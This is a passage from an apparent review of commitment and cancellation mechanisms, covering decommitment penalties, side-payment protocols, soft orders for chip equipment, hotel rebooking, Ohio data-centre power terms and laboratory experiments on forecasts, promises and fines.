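The deposit rule addresses buyers who lie about their plans. But a buyer may also announce a plan honestly and later find a better one, and holding the buyer to the old plan can waste more value than it protects.

Singh would let a debtor cancel at will but let the context, such as a marketplace, decide the consequences. If a tsunami destroys a merchant's factory and the merchant refunds its customers, the marketplace may impose no penalty. If the merchant cancels because it can now charge more, the marketplace may expel it. This is regulation, whereas regimentation makes a breach impossible. Ye and Tan propose contracts that use regimentation, in which the system automatically stops an agent that exhausts its budget. An operator can stop its own agents this way, but a provider can't force someone else's agent to buy.

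The creditor may lack the information needed to judge an excuse. The merchant may be the only one who knows how badly the tsunami damaged the factory, and has a reason to exaggerate. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) makes this point against contingency contracts, which set out in advance what each side owes in each event. The parties may also fail to foresee an event, and even ten events that may or may not happen produce 1,024 combinations.

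They instead propose a levelled commitment contract, which sets a decommitment penalty for each side. Either side can leave for any reason by paying its penalty to the other, so nobody has to verify the reason. A travel agent's software could reserve rooms at three hotels under such contracts and then cancel two by paying the penalties, and each hotel would know what the reservation was worth. Mitsubishi applied these contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

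In their numerical example, a customer needs a job done and a supplier can take on only one job. Each will receive an outside offer before the work starts. The customer's best alternative price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, averaging 50. The supplier's best alternative job pays anything from 0 to 110, averaging 55. The customer would not accept a binding price above 50 and the supplier would not accept one below 55, so no binding contract suits both.

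Suppose they agree on 52.5 and let the supplier leave for a penalty of 20. The supplier leaves if it gets an offer above 72.5, which happens about 34% of the time. The customer then collects 20 and pays 50 on average for a replacement, a net cost of 30. Both sides now do better than they would without a contract. Sandholm and Lesser also let the customer leave, for a penalty of 30. The expected results are:

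| | Customer pays | Supplier earns |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Only the supplier may leave | 44.8 | 58.9 |
| Both may leave | 45.8 | 61.7 |

If only the supplier may leave, its penalty must be between 2.5 and about 34 for both sides to gain. A smaller penalty compensates the customer too little for agreeing to pay 52.5, and a larger one makes leaving too expensive for the supplier.

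The advantage extends beyond these numbers. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, under fairly mild conditions, for any binding contract there is a levelled contract that makes both sides better off. For example, this is true if the supplier's offers have an upper limit and the customer has some chance of finding a price below what the supplier can expect to earn elsewhere.

### Waiting for the other side to go first

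In the table, the customer pays slightly more when it too may leave. Its exit right gives the supplier a reason to wait.

Suppose the supplier has to decide first and holds an outside offer of 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after paying its penalty, which is more than the contract price of 52.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that the customer has found a price below 22.5 and will leave. If the supplier has stayed, it then collects the customer's penalty of 30 and takes the outside job, for a total of 110. Staying is therefore worth 65.4 on average, which is more than 60, so the supplier stays. It leaves only if its offer is above 87.0, whereas an offer above 72.5 would be enough if the customer were certain to stay.

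This can keep a wasteful contract in force. If the customer could have the job done elsewhere for 40, the supplier gives up work worth 80 to save the customer 40. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that parties will sometimes keep contracts they should have broken. Their results already account for this behaviour, and the levelled contract still performs better.

For the same price and penalties, the supplier is less reluctant to leave if both sides decide simultaneously than if one decides first, and least reluctant if neither pays when both leave. But *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that all these procedures produce the same expected combined payoff if both parties are risk-neutral and choose the best price and penalties for each procedure.

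Even if two agents are supposed to decide simultaneously, one that hears that the other is leaving can collect the penalty by claiming that it meant to stay. To prevent this, each agent can send its decision encrypted and disclose the key only after receiving the other's message.

Sandholm and Lesser also suggest penalties that rise with time, mainly to stop agents from leaving and re-signing the same deal in an endless loop. Rising penalties would help the honest buyer in the computing example too. If the provider allows free cancellation until it starts to build, a low buyer gains nothing by lying and then cancelling, because the lie helps it only if the provider builds the extra units. A high buyer that learns of a fall in demand before building starts can cancel without charge. If it learns of half of these falls in time, its average loss drops from 24 to 12. The free period has to end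 sooner if the provider turns other customers away because of the reservation.

All these calculations assume that each side knows the other's odds of receiving a good offer. When both sides face uncertain offers, one side's misjudgement can also hurt the other. For instance, a supplier that overestimates the customer's chance of leaving will wait too long, and the customer will lose the penalty it would have collected.

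### Promises that undermine cooperation

A deposit from the buyer alone is enough, because if the provider believes the buyer, building is in the provider's own interest. The problem is harder when each side wants the other to make a binding commitment.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study games in which players can make binding promises to pay before they act. In their example, two firms, here called Ash and Birch, can each contribute to something they share. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 4. If neither does, both get nothing. Each firm does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

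A seemingly easy remedy is for each firm to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each still gains 2. A firm that holds back gets 4 but has to pay 2, so it is no better off than if it had contributed.

However, neither firm would choose to make that promise if the other had made it. Suppose Birch has promised 2. Ash can instead offer to pay Birch 1.1 for every contribution, including Ash's own. Contributing now costs Ash so much that it certainly won't do it. Birch still contributes, because it ends up with 0.1 instead of nothing. Ash gets 2.9, which is better than 2, but the two firms together get 3 instead of 4.

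Either firm could secure almost 3 if it alone could make promises. Cooperation yields only 4 in total, so the firms can't both get that much, and at least one always has a reason to change its offer. Jackson and Wilkie show that in some games binding promises even destroy a good outcome that the players could have reached without them.

Deposits have the same problem. If Birch posts a deposit of 3 that it forfeits to Ash by holding back, Birch will contribute. Ash then does best to post nothing, hold back and gain 4, so neither firm wants to post first. A platform could solve this by holding both deposits and activating them only if both arrive, provided it enforces no other promises between the two firms. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions such as bonding agents and limits on permissible contracts to emerge where free contracting fails.

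Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, work out two such institutions. In one, the players vote after all the promises are public, and any player can void the whole set. If Ash makes its lopsided offer, both firms vote to void the promises and end up with nothing, so Ash has no reason to try. The weakness is that Birch would rather have 0.1 than nothing. The threat to void still holds because one vote is enough, so neither firm can save the deal by changing only its own vote.

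Players can rarely annul each other's binding contracts, so the paper's main proposal is that they make promises in small steps. Suppose two firms can each keep their old system or switch to a new one. If both keep the old one, each gets 0, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. If both switch, one gains 10 and the other loses 3. The winner could pledge to compensate the loser, but with a single binding offer it would pledge only 1. The loser would then lose 2 by switching, the same as if it kept the old system while the winner switched.

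Under the staged procedure, the winner can pledge at most 1 per round, and another round takes place only if both agree. After six rounds, the winner has gained 4 and the loser 3. If either departs from this path, they stop and keep the old system. The cap keeps every single pledge too small to upset that fallback. Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in nearly all finite games where cooperation would make everyone better off than in an existing equilibrium. They acknowledge that players may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists, and suggest a default such as an equal split. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that letting two players take turns making offers also produces more efficiency, of a certain type, than having them make offers simultaneously.

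### Credible threats

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers, here called Ana and Ben, head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 10. If only Ana swerves, she gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If only Ben swerves, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 0.

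Ana binds herself to pay Ben 20 if she swerves and he doesn't. If Ben drives straight, swerving would now leave her with −19, which is worse than a crash, so she will drive straight whatever he does. Ben therefore swerves, so Ana gets 2, Ben gets nothing, and she never has to pay. If Ana had swerved and Ben had driven straight, they would have had 3 between them instead of 2. An agent competing for scarce capacity could use the same tactic by posting a deposit that it loses if it gives way.

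Leskelä describes a possible arbitrator for AI systems that would verify commitments but not punish anyone. It could make agreements more stable, but unless it refused some commitments, it would certify Ana's threat as readily as an honest buyer's reservation.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed that a commitment should exist only once the creditor accepts it, so that people could refuse threats. Singh disagrees, because a merchant's offer binds the merchant before any customer replies, and because a malicious agent can do harm without a formal commitment. The creditor can also ignore the commitment or release the debtor from it. Release would help Ben, who is the creditor for the 20. If he can waive the payment before they drive, Ana's threat would no longer work. Release would not help him if the money went to a third party, so platforms have a reason to pay forfeited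 deposits to the other side and let that side waive them.

Another defence is to cap how much an agent can pledge in each round. Ana has to pledge more than 11 before she would rather crash than swerve. With a cap of 1 per round, that takes twelve rounds, and Ben can end the process after the first.

However, letting people veto any commitment they disliked would go too far. In one of Singh's examples, the president of an organisation commits to punishing any treasurer who embezzles funds. Bob accepts this as an ordinary member and later becomes treasurer. The commitment is useful because he can't withdraw his consent then. The same holds for a decommitment penalty, which both sides accept before either knows who will want to leave.

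## Field records: soft orders for chip-making equipment and cancellable bookings

Chip manufacturers place what the industry calls soft orders for production equipment, telling suppliers two years or more ahead which machines they expect to need. The manufacturers may then change the delivery date or cancel without charge. Contract theory suggests that suppliers should give soft orders little weight unless the buyer has a reputation to protect. The records of one large buyer show how its suppliers responded.

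### Soft orders and cancellations

Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chip makers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average and as much as $10 million. Each type of machine came from a single supplier, so the buyer could not switch to another if that supplier was late.

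The buyer usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted delivery. Building the machine took longer than that, so to deliver on time, a supplier had to start work while the order was still soft.

Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm. The buyer cancelled the rest, but that doesn't prove it had exaggerated its needs. Demand for chips can fall in two years, and a plant may get more out of its existing machines than expected. But the buyer also had a motive to inflate its forecasts. Industry observers estimated that a one-hour delay in installing capacity cost more than $100,000, while cancelling a soft order cost nothing. A supplier could not tell whether the buyer had exaggerated or its needs had changed.

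Terwiesch and colleagues therefore measured forecast inflation using what a supplier could see. They took the number of soft orders the buyer had cancelled with a supplier in the previous three months and divided it by all the buyer's orders with that supplier. This measure inevitably includes cancellations caused by bad luck as well as by exaggeration.

They also measured forecast volatility by adding up all the changes to an order's delivery date. An order first scheduled for May, then moved up to March, then delayed to June has a volatility of five months. The average was 3.76 months, and one order reached 51.2. A second version averages these changes over the buyer's recent orders with the same supplier, which shows how much rescheduling that supplier had recently put up with.

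### Late machines and more cancellations

Terwiesch and colleagues linked these measures to delivery times using a duration analysis, which estimates how likely an order is to arrive at any given moment if it hasn't arrived yet. The method can include machines that were still on order when the data ended. An ordinary comparison of delivery times would leave them out and make suppliers look faster than they were. The analysis also accounts for the delivery time the buyer asked for, the machine's price and technology, the state of the industry, and delays that spread from one order to the next.

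Moving an order's date by a month added about a quarter of a month to its expected delivery time. If the average change across the buyer's recent orders with a supplier was a month larger, the next order also took 0.16 months longer, even if the buyer never changed its date.

Cancellations increased delays much more when the industry was busy. In an upturn, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days for a supplier with no recent cancellations to 91.2 days for one that had seen 45% of its orders cancelled. That is 1.59 days per percentage point, which the paper gives as its general result. In a downturn, the delay rose only from 7.6 to 14.1 days, or about 0.14 days per point. The difference makes sense because in an upturn a cancelled order takes up capacity that the supplier could have sold to someone else.

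The buyer also cancelled more soft orders with suppliers that had delivered late in the previous six months. Terwiesch and colleagues write that one week of past lateness made a cancellation 19 percentage points more likely, but this looks like an overstatement. They took the figure directly from a logit model, where a coefficient of 0.19 means that the odds of cancellation are 21% higher. That would raise the average cancellation rate from 46.8% to about 51.5%, an increase of less than five percentage points. The paper also reports lateness in months, so this is probably the effect of a whole month, not a week.

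Terwiesch and colleagues interpret the pattern as tit for tat, in which each side punishes the other for letting it down. The results changed little when they looked back six or nine months instead of three. But other explanations are possible. A buyer that expects late delivery may order extra machines to protect itself rather than to punish the supplier. Some suppliers may make complicated machines that are both hard to schedule and slow to build, and the analysis has no separate baseline for each supplier's usual speed. The buyer was also unusually powerful, and none of the 78 suppliers was entitled to compensation if the buyer cancelled. The records therefore can't show how either side would have behaved if cancelling had cost money.

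### What a supplier's timing implies

In a related study, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues collected 143 soft orders that a major chip maker placed with one of its largest equipment suppliers. The chip maker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100.

The supplier had to decide when to start building. If it started early, the buyer might cancel, or the machine might be ready before the buyer wanted it. If it waited for better information, it might deliver late. Suppose the chance of cancellation is *p*. A month of work on an order that the buyer later cancels costs *c*, a month of holding a finished machine costs *h*, and a month of delay costs *g*. The expected cost of a start date is then

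*p* × *c* × (months of wasted work) + (1 − *p*) × [*h* × (months early) + *g* × (months late)],

with each number of months averaged over what might happen.

Cohen and colleagues estimated the supplier's costs from the dates it chose. They assumed that it had chosen the best date for each order and worked out what costs would make those choices the best ones. This method gives only the ratios between the costs, so they set the cost of delay at 1. The estimated cost of cancellation was then 2.1, and that of holding was 3.0.

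These ratios imply a very cautious supplier. Even with no risk of cancellation, its cheapest plan would be to start so late that the chance of missing the delivery date is *h*/(*g* + *h*), or about 75%, compared with 50% if holding and delay cost the same. The risk of cancellation makes the best start date even later. Such caution may have suited the supplier, which could not lose the order to a competitor, although a poor record could hurt its chances of winning later business. It was expensive for the two firms together, because a late machine can leave part of a chip plant idle, while an early one only needs storage and ties up capital.

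The estimates depend on two strong assumptions. The supplier kept no record of when it started work, so Cohen and colleagues inferred start dates from finish dates and estimated production times. They also had to assume that the supplier timed its work deliberately, because a badly organised supplier that kept starting late would look much like one that feared cancellations. The model accounts for 40% of the variation in finish dates.

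Cohen and colleagues also used the model to simulate some remedies. The expected delay at the time was a little under 0.4 months:

| Change in the supplier's costs | Reduction in expected delay |
|---|---|
| Cost of delay doubles, for example through a late fee | 0.15 months |
| Holding cost halves | 0.10 months |
| Cancellation cost halves | 0.03 months |
| Holding and cancellation costs both halve | 0.15 months |

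Paying half of the supplier's cancellation costs would thus speed up delivery by only about a day, but the simulation behind this estimate keeps the buyer's behaviour fixed. A cancellation fee would also discourage the buyer from placing orders it doubts it will need, which could matter more than the compensation. Cohen and colleagues recommend a fee for both reasons, but they had no data from a period when the buyer paid one.

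After seeing the results, the buyer began to give some forecasts as ranges, such as five to ten machines in a year. The supplier can see from a range how uncertain the buyer is, which it can't see from a single number. But announcing a range still costs the buyer nothing, so a buyer that wants spare capacity can exaggerate both ends.

Evidence from other industries is mostly anecdotal. Cohen and colleagues recount that Boeing struggled to build more 747s in 1997 because its suppliers apparently didn't believe its optimistic forecasts. A year later, after the Asian financial crisis, the suppliers' caution looked wise. In 2001 Boeing was itself the supplier when Northwest Airlines cancelled a soft order for 23 jets.

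### Repeat business instead of penalties

Large firms keep using non-binding forecasts despite the trouble they cause. Aircraft and chip-equipment makers still mostly sell at a plain price per unit, even though theorists have designed other contracts for them. *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* suggests that firms may not need such contracts if they expect to keep doing business with each other.

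In the computing example, suppose the buyer returns every month and has a one-in-ten chance of high demand each time. The provider believes the buyer's forecasts until the buyer announces high demand and then uses only 40 units, after which the provider never believes them again. A lie gains the buyer 120, but half the time the buyer needs only 40 units, which exposes the lie. Being believed is worth 240 in one month out of ten, or 24 a month on average. The buyer therefore gains nothing by lying if it expects at least ten more months of business, because a one-in-two chance of losing 10 × 24 is an expected loss of 120.

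This rule is too harsh if honest plans sometimes fail, because a high buyer whose need occasionally drops to 40 units would eventually lose the provider's trust for good. The model in *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* avoids this by having the supplier score the customer over a review lasting many periods. A customer that forecasts high demand earns a point if it hasn't done so suspiciously often and its orders after such forecasts have been large enough on average. A customer that forecasts low demand earns a point if its orders after low forecasts haven't been too large. If the score is too low at the end of the review, the supplier ignores the customer's forecasts for a fixed number of periods and then starts a new review.

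The review has to be long because a short record provides little evidence. In the computing example, an honest buyer would announce high demand about 10% of the time. With the usual 95% margin, the provider would become suspicious after 25 months only if the buyer had announced high demand more than about 22% of the time. After 100 months, the threshold would fall to about 16%. A longer review catches smaller exaggerations and is less likely to condemn an honest customer for a run of bad luck. In the model, a longer review also brings a longer punishment.

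Under these rules, truthful forecasts can be an equilibrium even with a simple price per unit, and the supplier builds the capacity that is best for the two firms combined. This requires a customer that cares enough about future profits, a relationship that is unlikely to end soon, and tests that are accurate enough. Both firms must also do at least as well as they would without sharing forecasts. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) adds that this outcome is more likely in a stable industry where suppliers can easily detect exaggeration.

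The chip equipment market fits these conditions poorly, because orders rise and fall sharply from year to year and suppliers can't check buyers' reasons for cancelling. In the model's truthful equilibrium, the supplier would almost never have to punish a buyer, but in the chip maker's records, unreliable forecasts were regularly associated with slower service. Even so, nearly half the soft orders never led to a purchase. Repeat business let both sides retaliate but didn't make the forecasts reliable.

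Part of the reason may be how the buyer was organized. According to Cohen and colleagues, its individual plants made the forecasts. A plant that cancelled an order bore only part of the damage to the company's reputation. A company whose purchasing agents each handle one project could have the same problem.

The model also assumes that demand in each period is independent of demand in earlier periods. In an industry with booms, an honest customer may forecast high demand many times in a row, and a supplier that counted such forecasts would wrongly suspect it of dishonesty. The model has only two levels of demand, and the supplier knows how often each occurs. A provider dealing with a new kind of customer would have to learn those frequencies first.

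### Free cancellation in hotels

Hotel guests can also often cancel for free, and some now use software to do it. Services such as Pruvo track the price of a booked room and can automatically rebook the stay if the price drops. Kmiecik and Antonio, in *Cancel, rebook, save*, looked for such cases in 2,223,024 reservations at 628 Portuguese properties from 2022 to 2024.

Their data did not identify individual guests, so they matched cancellations to cheaper new bookings at the same property, for the same arrival date and number of guests, made within one minute before or after the cancellation. After cleaning the data, they found 18,519 matches among 1,973,137 reservations, or 0.94%. The average price per night fell from €132 to €110, and the new bookings totalled €1.24 million less than the old ones.

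The true share is probably higher, because a one-minute window mainly catches automated systems and misses a guest who cancels in the morning and books again after lunch. The detected share rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024.

Cancelling and rebooking differs from forecast inflation because these guests still planned to come on the same date, so the hotel was right to expect them. They only withdrew their agreement to the old price. A penalty above the average saving of €67 per stay would have made most of these switches pointless, but it would also have charged guests whose trips fell through. Kmiecik and Antonio suggest stricter cancellation terms where hotels lose a lot on each rebooking, and credits or extras for guests who notice a lower price.

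The other cancellations matter more to a hotel that wants to know who will turn up. Guests or their agents cancelled 12.4% of all reservations, and the matched rebookings make up only 7.55% of those cancellations. The rest could include people who gave up their trip and people who had reserved rooms at several hotels. The two groups can't be told apart because the records don't show bookings a guest made elsewhere. The records also contain no cancellation terms, so Kmiecik and Antonio could not compare guests who could cancel for free with guests who would have had to pay.

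### Charging for a place in Ohio's power queue

There are few good field comparisons of announcements made with and without a financial stake. The closest case is a recent one from the electricity industry, where data-centre developers ask utilities for power years before they need it. A utility that believes every request may build power lines that nobody uses, and other customers may have to pay for them.

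AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, temporarily stopped taking new data-centre requests because it had too many. According to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025 the state regulator ordered the utility to introduce special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

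The terms work like take-or-pay, a firm commitment to a minimum quantity. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) describes them as a 12-year contract with an 85% minimum demand charge and steep exit penalties. They apply to new data centres of 25 megawatts or more.

Developers first had to request a formal study of their power needs and pay for it. The law firm Vorys put the fee at $10,000 to $100,000. Those already in the queue had 45 days to apply, and anyone who missed a deadline went to the back. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the amounts that remained at each stage:

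| Stage | What the developer had committed | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Initial interest | No binding payment | More than 30 GW |
| Formal study | A fee of up to about $100,000 | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
| Signed agreement | Minimum bills for 12 years and exit fees | 5.6 GW |

The amount of power requested fell by more than half at each step. The first drop is surprising, since $100,000 is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre. A small fee could be enough to remove developers who had requested power in several places for a single project. But developers also knew they would later have to sign a 12-year contract, so many may have left because of that rather than the fee.

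AEP Ohio says the terms filtered out speculative projects, as intended. Critics quoted in WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* argue that the utility had overstated demand in the first place. If they are right, part of the fall reflects an inflated starting figure, not a change in developers' behavior. The Buckeye Institute worries that the terms will drive real projects to other states. A developer with an honest plan might well refuse to guarantee 12 years of payments if it can get power elsewhere without doing so, and the totals don't distinguish its exit from a speculator's. There is also no similar utility that kept its old terms to compare with.

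Later news suggests that strict terms haven't driven every large developer away. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reports that the utility's parent company raised its contracted large loads by 22% in October 2026, to 84 gigawatts across its business. Most of the increase came from one 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, which is almost twice the combined size of the agreements signed by February.

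A smaller queue is also not necessarily accurate. The projects that signed by February are due to start taking power by 2030. Until then, nobody can check whether the developers who agreed to the payments will use what they reserved, or whether some found extra capacity worth paying for.

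## Laboratory experiments with people: talk, promises and fines

The field records show how many announced plans fell through, but not how many of the buyers had lied. In a laboratory, experimenters know what each buyer knew when it announced its plan. They can also remove the effect of reputation by pairing strangers anonymously, and change one cost at a time.

### Forecasts that should have carried no information

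The experiment in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* uses a demand model like Özer and Wei's, with one person playing a manufacturer and another a supplier. Demand is the sum of two random numbers. The first, which only the manufacturer sees, ranges from 100 to 400. The second, which neither player sees, ranges from −75 to 75 in two of the four treatments and from −25 to 25 in the other two. The manufacturer sends the supplier a forecast, which costs nothing to send and can be true or false, and the supplier builds capacity. The manufacturer then buys whatever it can sell, up to that capacity.

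The supplier sells each unit to the manufacturer for 75 experimental dollars, and the manufacturer resells it for 100. The manufacturer earns 25 on every unit sold and pays nothing for idle capacity. Each unit of capacity costs the supplier 60 in half of the treatments and 15 in the others. Participants played 100 rounds, with a new random partner each time, and earned $81.74 on average.

In standard theory, the supplier should ignore the forecast. At a cost of 60, a supplier builds a unit only if it has at least an 80% chance of selling it. When demand is most uncertain, a supplier that ignores the forecast builds about 159 units every time. A supplier that knew the manufacturer's true forecast would build 45 fewer units than that forecast, which averages 205 units built.

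In all four treatments, manufacturers with higher private forecasts sent higher messages, and suppliers built more when told more. The link was weakest when capacity was expensive and demand most uncertain. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, repeated that treatment because it offered the strongest test of the result. They recruited 90 people at Cornell and Michigan, compared with eight in the original. Their regressions give these values for a manufacturer whose true forecast is 250, the middle of the range:

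| | Original, first 30 rounds | Cornell | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the manufacturer sends | 313 | 287 | 276 |
| Capacity if the supplier believes it | 268 | 242 | 231 |
| Capacity the supplier builds | 204 | 222 | 212 |
| Extra capacity per extra unit of true forecast | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the original sample, manufacturers exaggerated their forecasts by about 63 units and suppliers subtracted about 64, so average capacity was almost what fully informed suppliers would have built. But suppliers could correct only for typical exaggeration, because they didn't know who was exaggerating. When the true forecast rose by one unit, capacity rose by only 0.43, whereas an informed supplier would have added one unit. In the replications, manufacturers exaggerated less and suppliers removed only part of the exaggeration, yet the last row hardly changed.

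Manufacturers could have earned more by exaggerating more. At Cornell, a manufacturer with a forecast of 250 could have reported 400, and the average supplier would then have built 290 units instead of 222. The manufacturer would have gained about 24 cents in a round where participants earned roughly a dollar. Most people resisted a temptation of that size, but we can't infer much from this about how a purchasing manager with millions at stake would behave.

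In the *Electronic Companion* to the original paper, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) report that suppliers in every treatment built less capacity than the forecasts would have justified. When demand was most uncertain, manufacturers exaggerated their forecasts by about 44 units less if capacity was cheap, presumably because suppliers then build plenty anyway. Narrowing the hidden part of demand reduced exaggeration only when capacity was expensive. More than two thirds of the participants behaved much the same throughout. Most of the exceptions were in the treatment with expensive capacity and little uncertainty, where manufacturers noticed that suppliers were building little and exaggerated more to make up for it.

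Forecasts worked better when the same two people played together repeatedly. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (Özer, Zheng and Ren, 2014) likewise found that the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained trust among Chinese participants.

### Free forecasts combined with reservation fees

If free talk already carries some information, a reservation fee adds less. *Strategic risk in contract design* (Sadrieh and Voigt, 2013) describes a choice between relying on trust, which can give firms the best joint result, and relying on a menu of contracts, which gives a second-best result but requires less trust.

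Schiffels and Voigt, in *Capacity Reservation and Wholesale Price Contracts under Forecast Sharing*, compared the two contracts directly. They kept the prices and costs of the earlier experiment but simplified demand, which was equally likely to be low (0 to 200 units) or high (200 to 400). The buyer knew which and could send a free message saying "low" or "high", or no message. Under a plain price, the supplier then chose a capacity. Under a reservation contract, it offered a menu with a free option and two others, each with a capacity and a fee that it set. The 234 participants played 30 rounds with changing partners.

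A buyer usually has a motive to exaggerate its demand, but before a supplier writes a menu, the buyer wants to understate it, because a supplier that expects high demand charges higher fees. In theory, the supplier ignores the buyer's message under either contract, and only the buyer's choice from the menu reveals its type. The theory predicts that the menu will more than double the firms' joint profit when capacity is expensive and raise it by 8% when capacity is cheap.

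These are the results for rounds in which the buyer sent a forecast, worked out from the outcomes that Schiffels and Voigt report:

| | Plain price | Menu with fees |
|---|---|---|
| Low-demand buyers who claimed high demand: expensive capacity | 41% | 18% |
| Low-demand buyers who claimed high demand: cheap capacity | 52% | 12% |
| Joint profit per round: expensive capacity | 76 cents | 88 cents |
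| Joint profit per round: cheap capacity | 110 cents | 107 cents |

The menu raised joint profit when capacity was expensive, but by far less than predicted. When capacity was cheap, the difference in joint profit was not statistically significant. The shortfall arose partly because the plain price did better than predicted when capacity was expensive. About half of the low-demand buyers told the truth without any reward for doing so, and suppliers took what they said into account.

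The menu's advantage came almost entirely from rounds in which buyers lied. When capacity was expensive, low-demand buyers who falsely claimed high demand caused an average joint loss of 64 cents a round under the plain price. Under the menu, the same lie left a joint profit of 2 cents. The supplier believed the claim and offered large capacities at high fees, which the low-demand buyer didn't want. The buyer took the free option, which came with little capacity, 65% of the time and never took the largest one. When low-demand buyers told the truth, joint profit was 16 cents under the plain price and 17 under the menu.

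People also used the menus less well than theory assumes. Suppliers trusted the messages so much that they often offered nothing suitable for the other type of buyer. After a "low" message, fewer than 14% of the reservation options had a capacity above 200. Suppliers set fees too low, at about 17 per unit of expensive capacity, compared with 21 to 23 in the best menu. Buyers chose their most profitable option only 69% of the time.

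Such mistakes can be expensive for a supplier because the theoretically best menu leaves buyers almost indifferent between its options. When capacity is expensive, the menu offers 64 units for a fee of 1,344 and 280 units for 6,344. A high-demand buyer expects to earn 256 from either option, while the supplier expects to earn 9,344 if the buyer takes the large one and 2,304 if it takes the small one. A buyer that resents the terms can therefore cost the supplier about 7,000 by taking the small option, without losing anything itself.

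Inderfurth, Sadrieh and Voigt, in *The Impact of Information Sharing on Supply Chain Performance*, found the same weakness in an earlier experiment that also allowed free messages before contracting. Profits fell well short of the prediction even though software wrote the best menu for each supplier's beliefs, which rules out badly designed menus as the cause. They attribute much of the loss to contracts that work poorly given how people actually choose.

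A provider can protect itself by making the intended option clearly better for the buyer. In the computing example, a fee of 239 for the extra 40 units would in theory separate high buyers from low buyers, but a high buyer would lose only 1 by refusing it. At a fee of 180, a high buyer would lose 60 by refusing and a low buyer would lose 60 by accepting. The provider gives up some revenue but no longer depends on the buyer calculating perfectly.

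Schiffels and Voigt point out that their design probably encouraged honesty. Demand above 200 was possible only for a high-demand buyer, so each round's outcome exposed any lie. Buyers may have disliked being caught, even by someone they were unlikely to meet in the next round. Buyers also could not cancel their orders in protest at the fees, as a powerful customer might.

### Promises that people keep and fines that people pay

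People also keep promises when nobody could catch them breaking one. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), an investor chose between taking $5 for each player and trusting a partner. A trusted partner could keep $14 and leave the investor nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave the partner $10 and the investor a five-in-six chance of $12. An investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had kept the $14 or rolled badly.

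Without messages, 44% of partners chose to roll. When partners could first send the investor a free written message, 67% did so, and investors trusted them more often. Many of the messages were promises. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a promise raises the investor's expectations, and that people feel guilty about letting others down. In game theory's terms, this guilt would make a promise more than cheap talk, because breaking it would carry a penalty, though only a psychological one.

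A small fine can weaken that restraint. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa whose staff had to wait when parents collected children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups rose and settled at nearly twice their earlier level, while there was no such change at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after about three months, parents kept coming late.

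Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teachers until the fine turned extra time into something they could buy. Or parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, when before they could only guess at the consequences. Either explanation would apply to a deposit, since the buyer knows exactly what breaking a plan costs.

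The computing example shows how setting a deposit too low could backfire. Suppose 41% of low buyers claim to be high, as in the experiment with expensive capacity, and the rest are honest without any charge. About 21% of the buyers who say "high" would then be telling the truth. The provider gains by building 80 units once that share reaches 20%, so it would act on the claim.

Now suppose the provider charges 1 for each idle unit. A lie then costs a low buyer 20 on average and brings in 120. If the charge makes the honest buyers feel free to lie and pay, everyone says "high" and only 10% of the claims are true. The provider would then earn 158 on average from building 80 units, including the charges, and 160 from building 40, so it would ignore the claims again. Because of the small charge, it would have lost information it used to get for free. With a charge above about 1.1, building 80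 units would earn more than building 40, and with a charge above 6, a low buyer would lose money by lying.

How often this happens is uncertain. The day-care parents had made no forecasts, and the fine was small compared with their monthly fees. In the experiment by Schiffels and Voigt, buyers' forecasts were more truthful when fees were part of the deal, so charging money doesn't always make people less honest. But those fees also removed the buyers' reason to exaggerate. A charge smaller than the gain from lying leaves that reason in place and may remove the guilt. The day-care result also suggests that a provider that starts with a token deposit and later abolishes it may not restore the earlier level of honesty.

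### Language models in the same experiments

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine experiments on business decisions with language models in place of people. They gave 11 models instructions adapted from the original ones and told them to maximise profit. They counted a result as reproduced if the effect had the same direction as in the original experiment and a p-value below 0.01. The models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of LLaMA and Qwen, are now old, and none used a reasoning mode.

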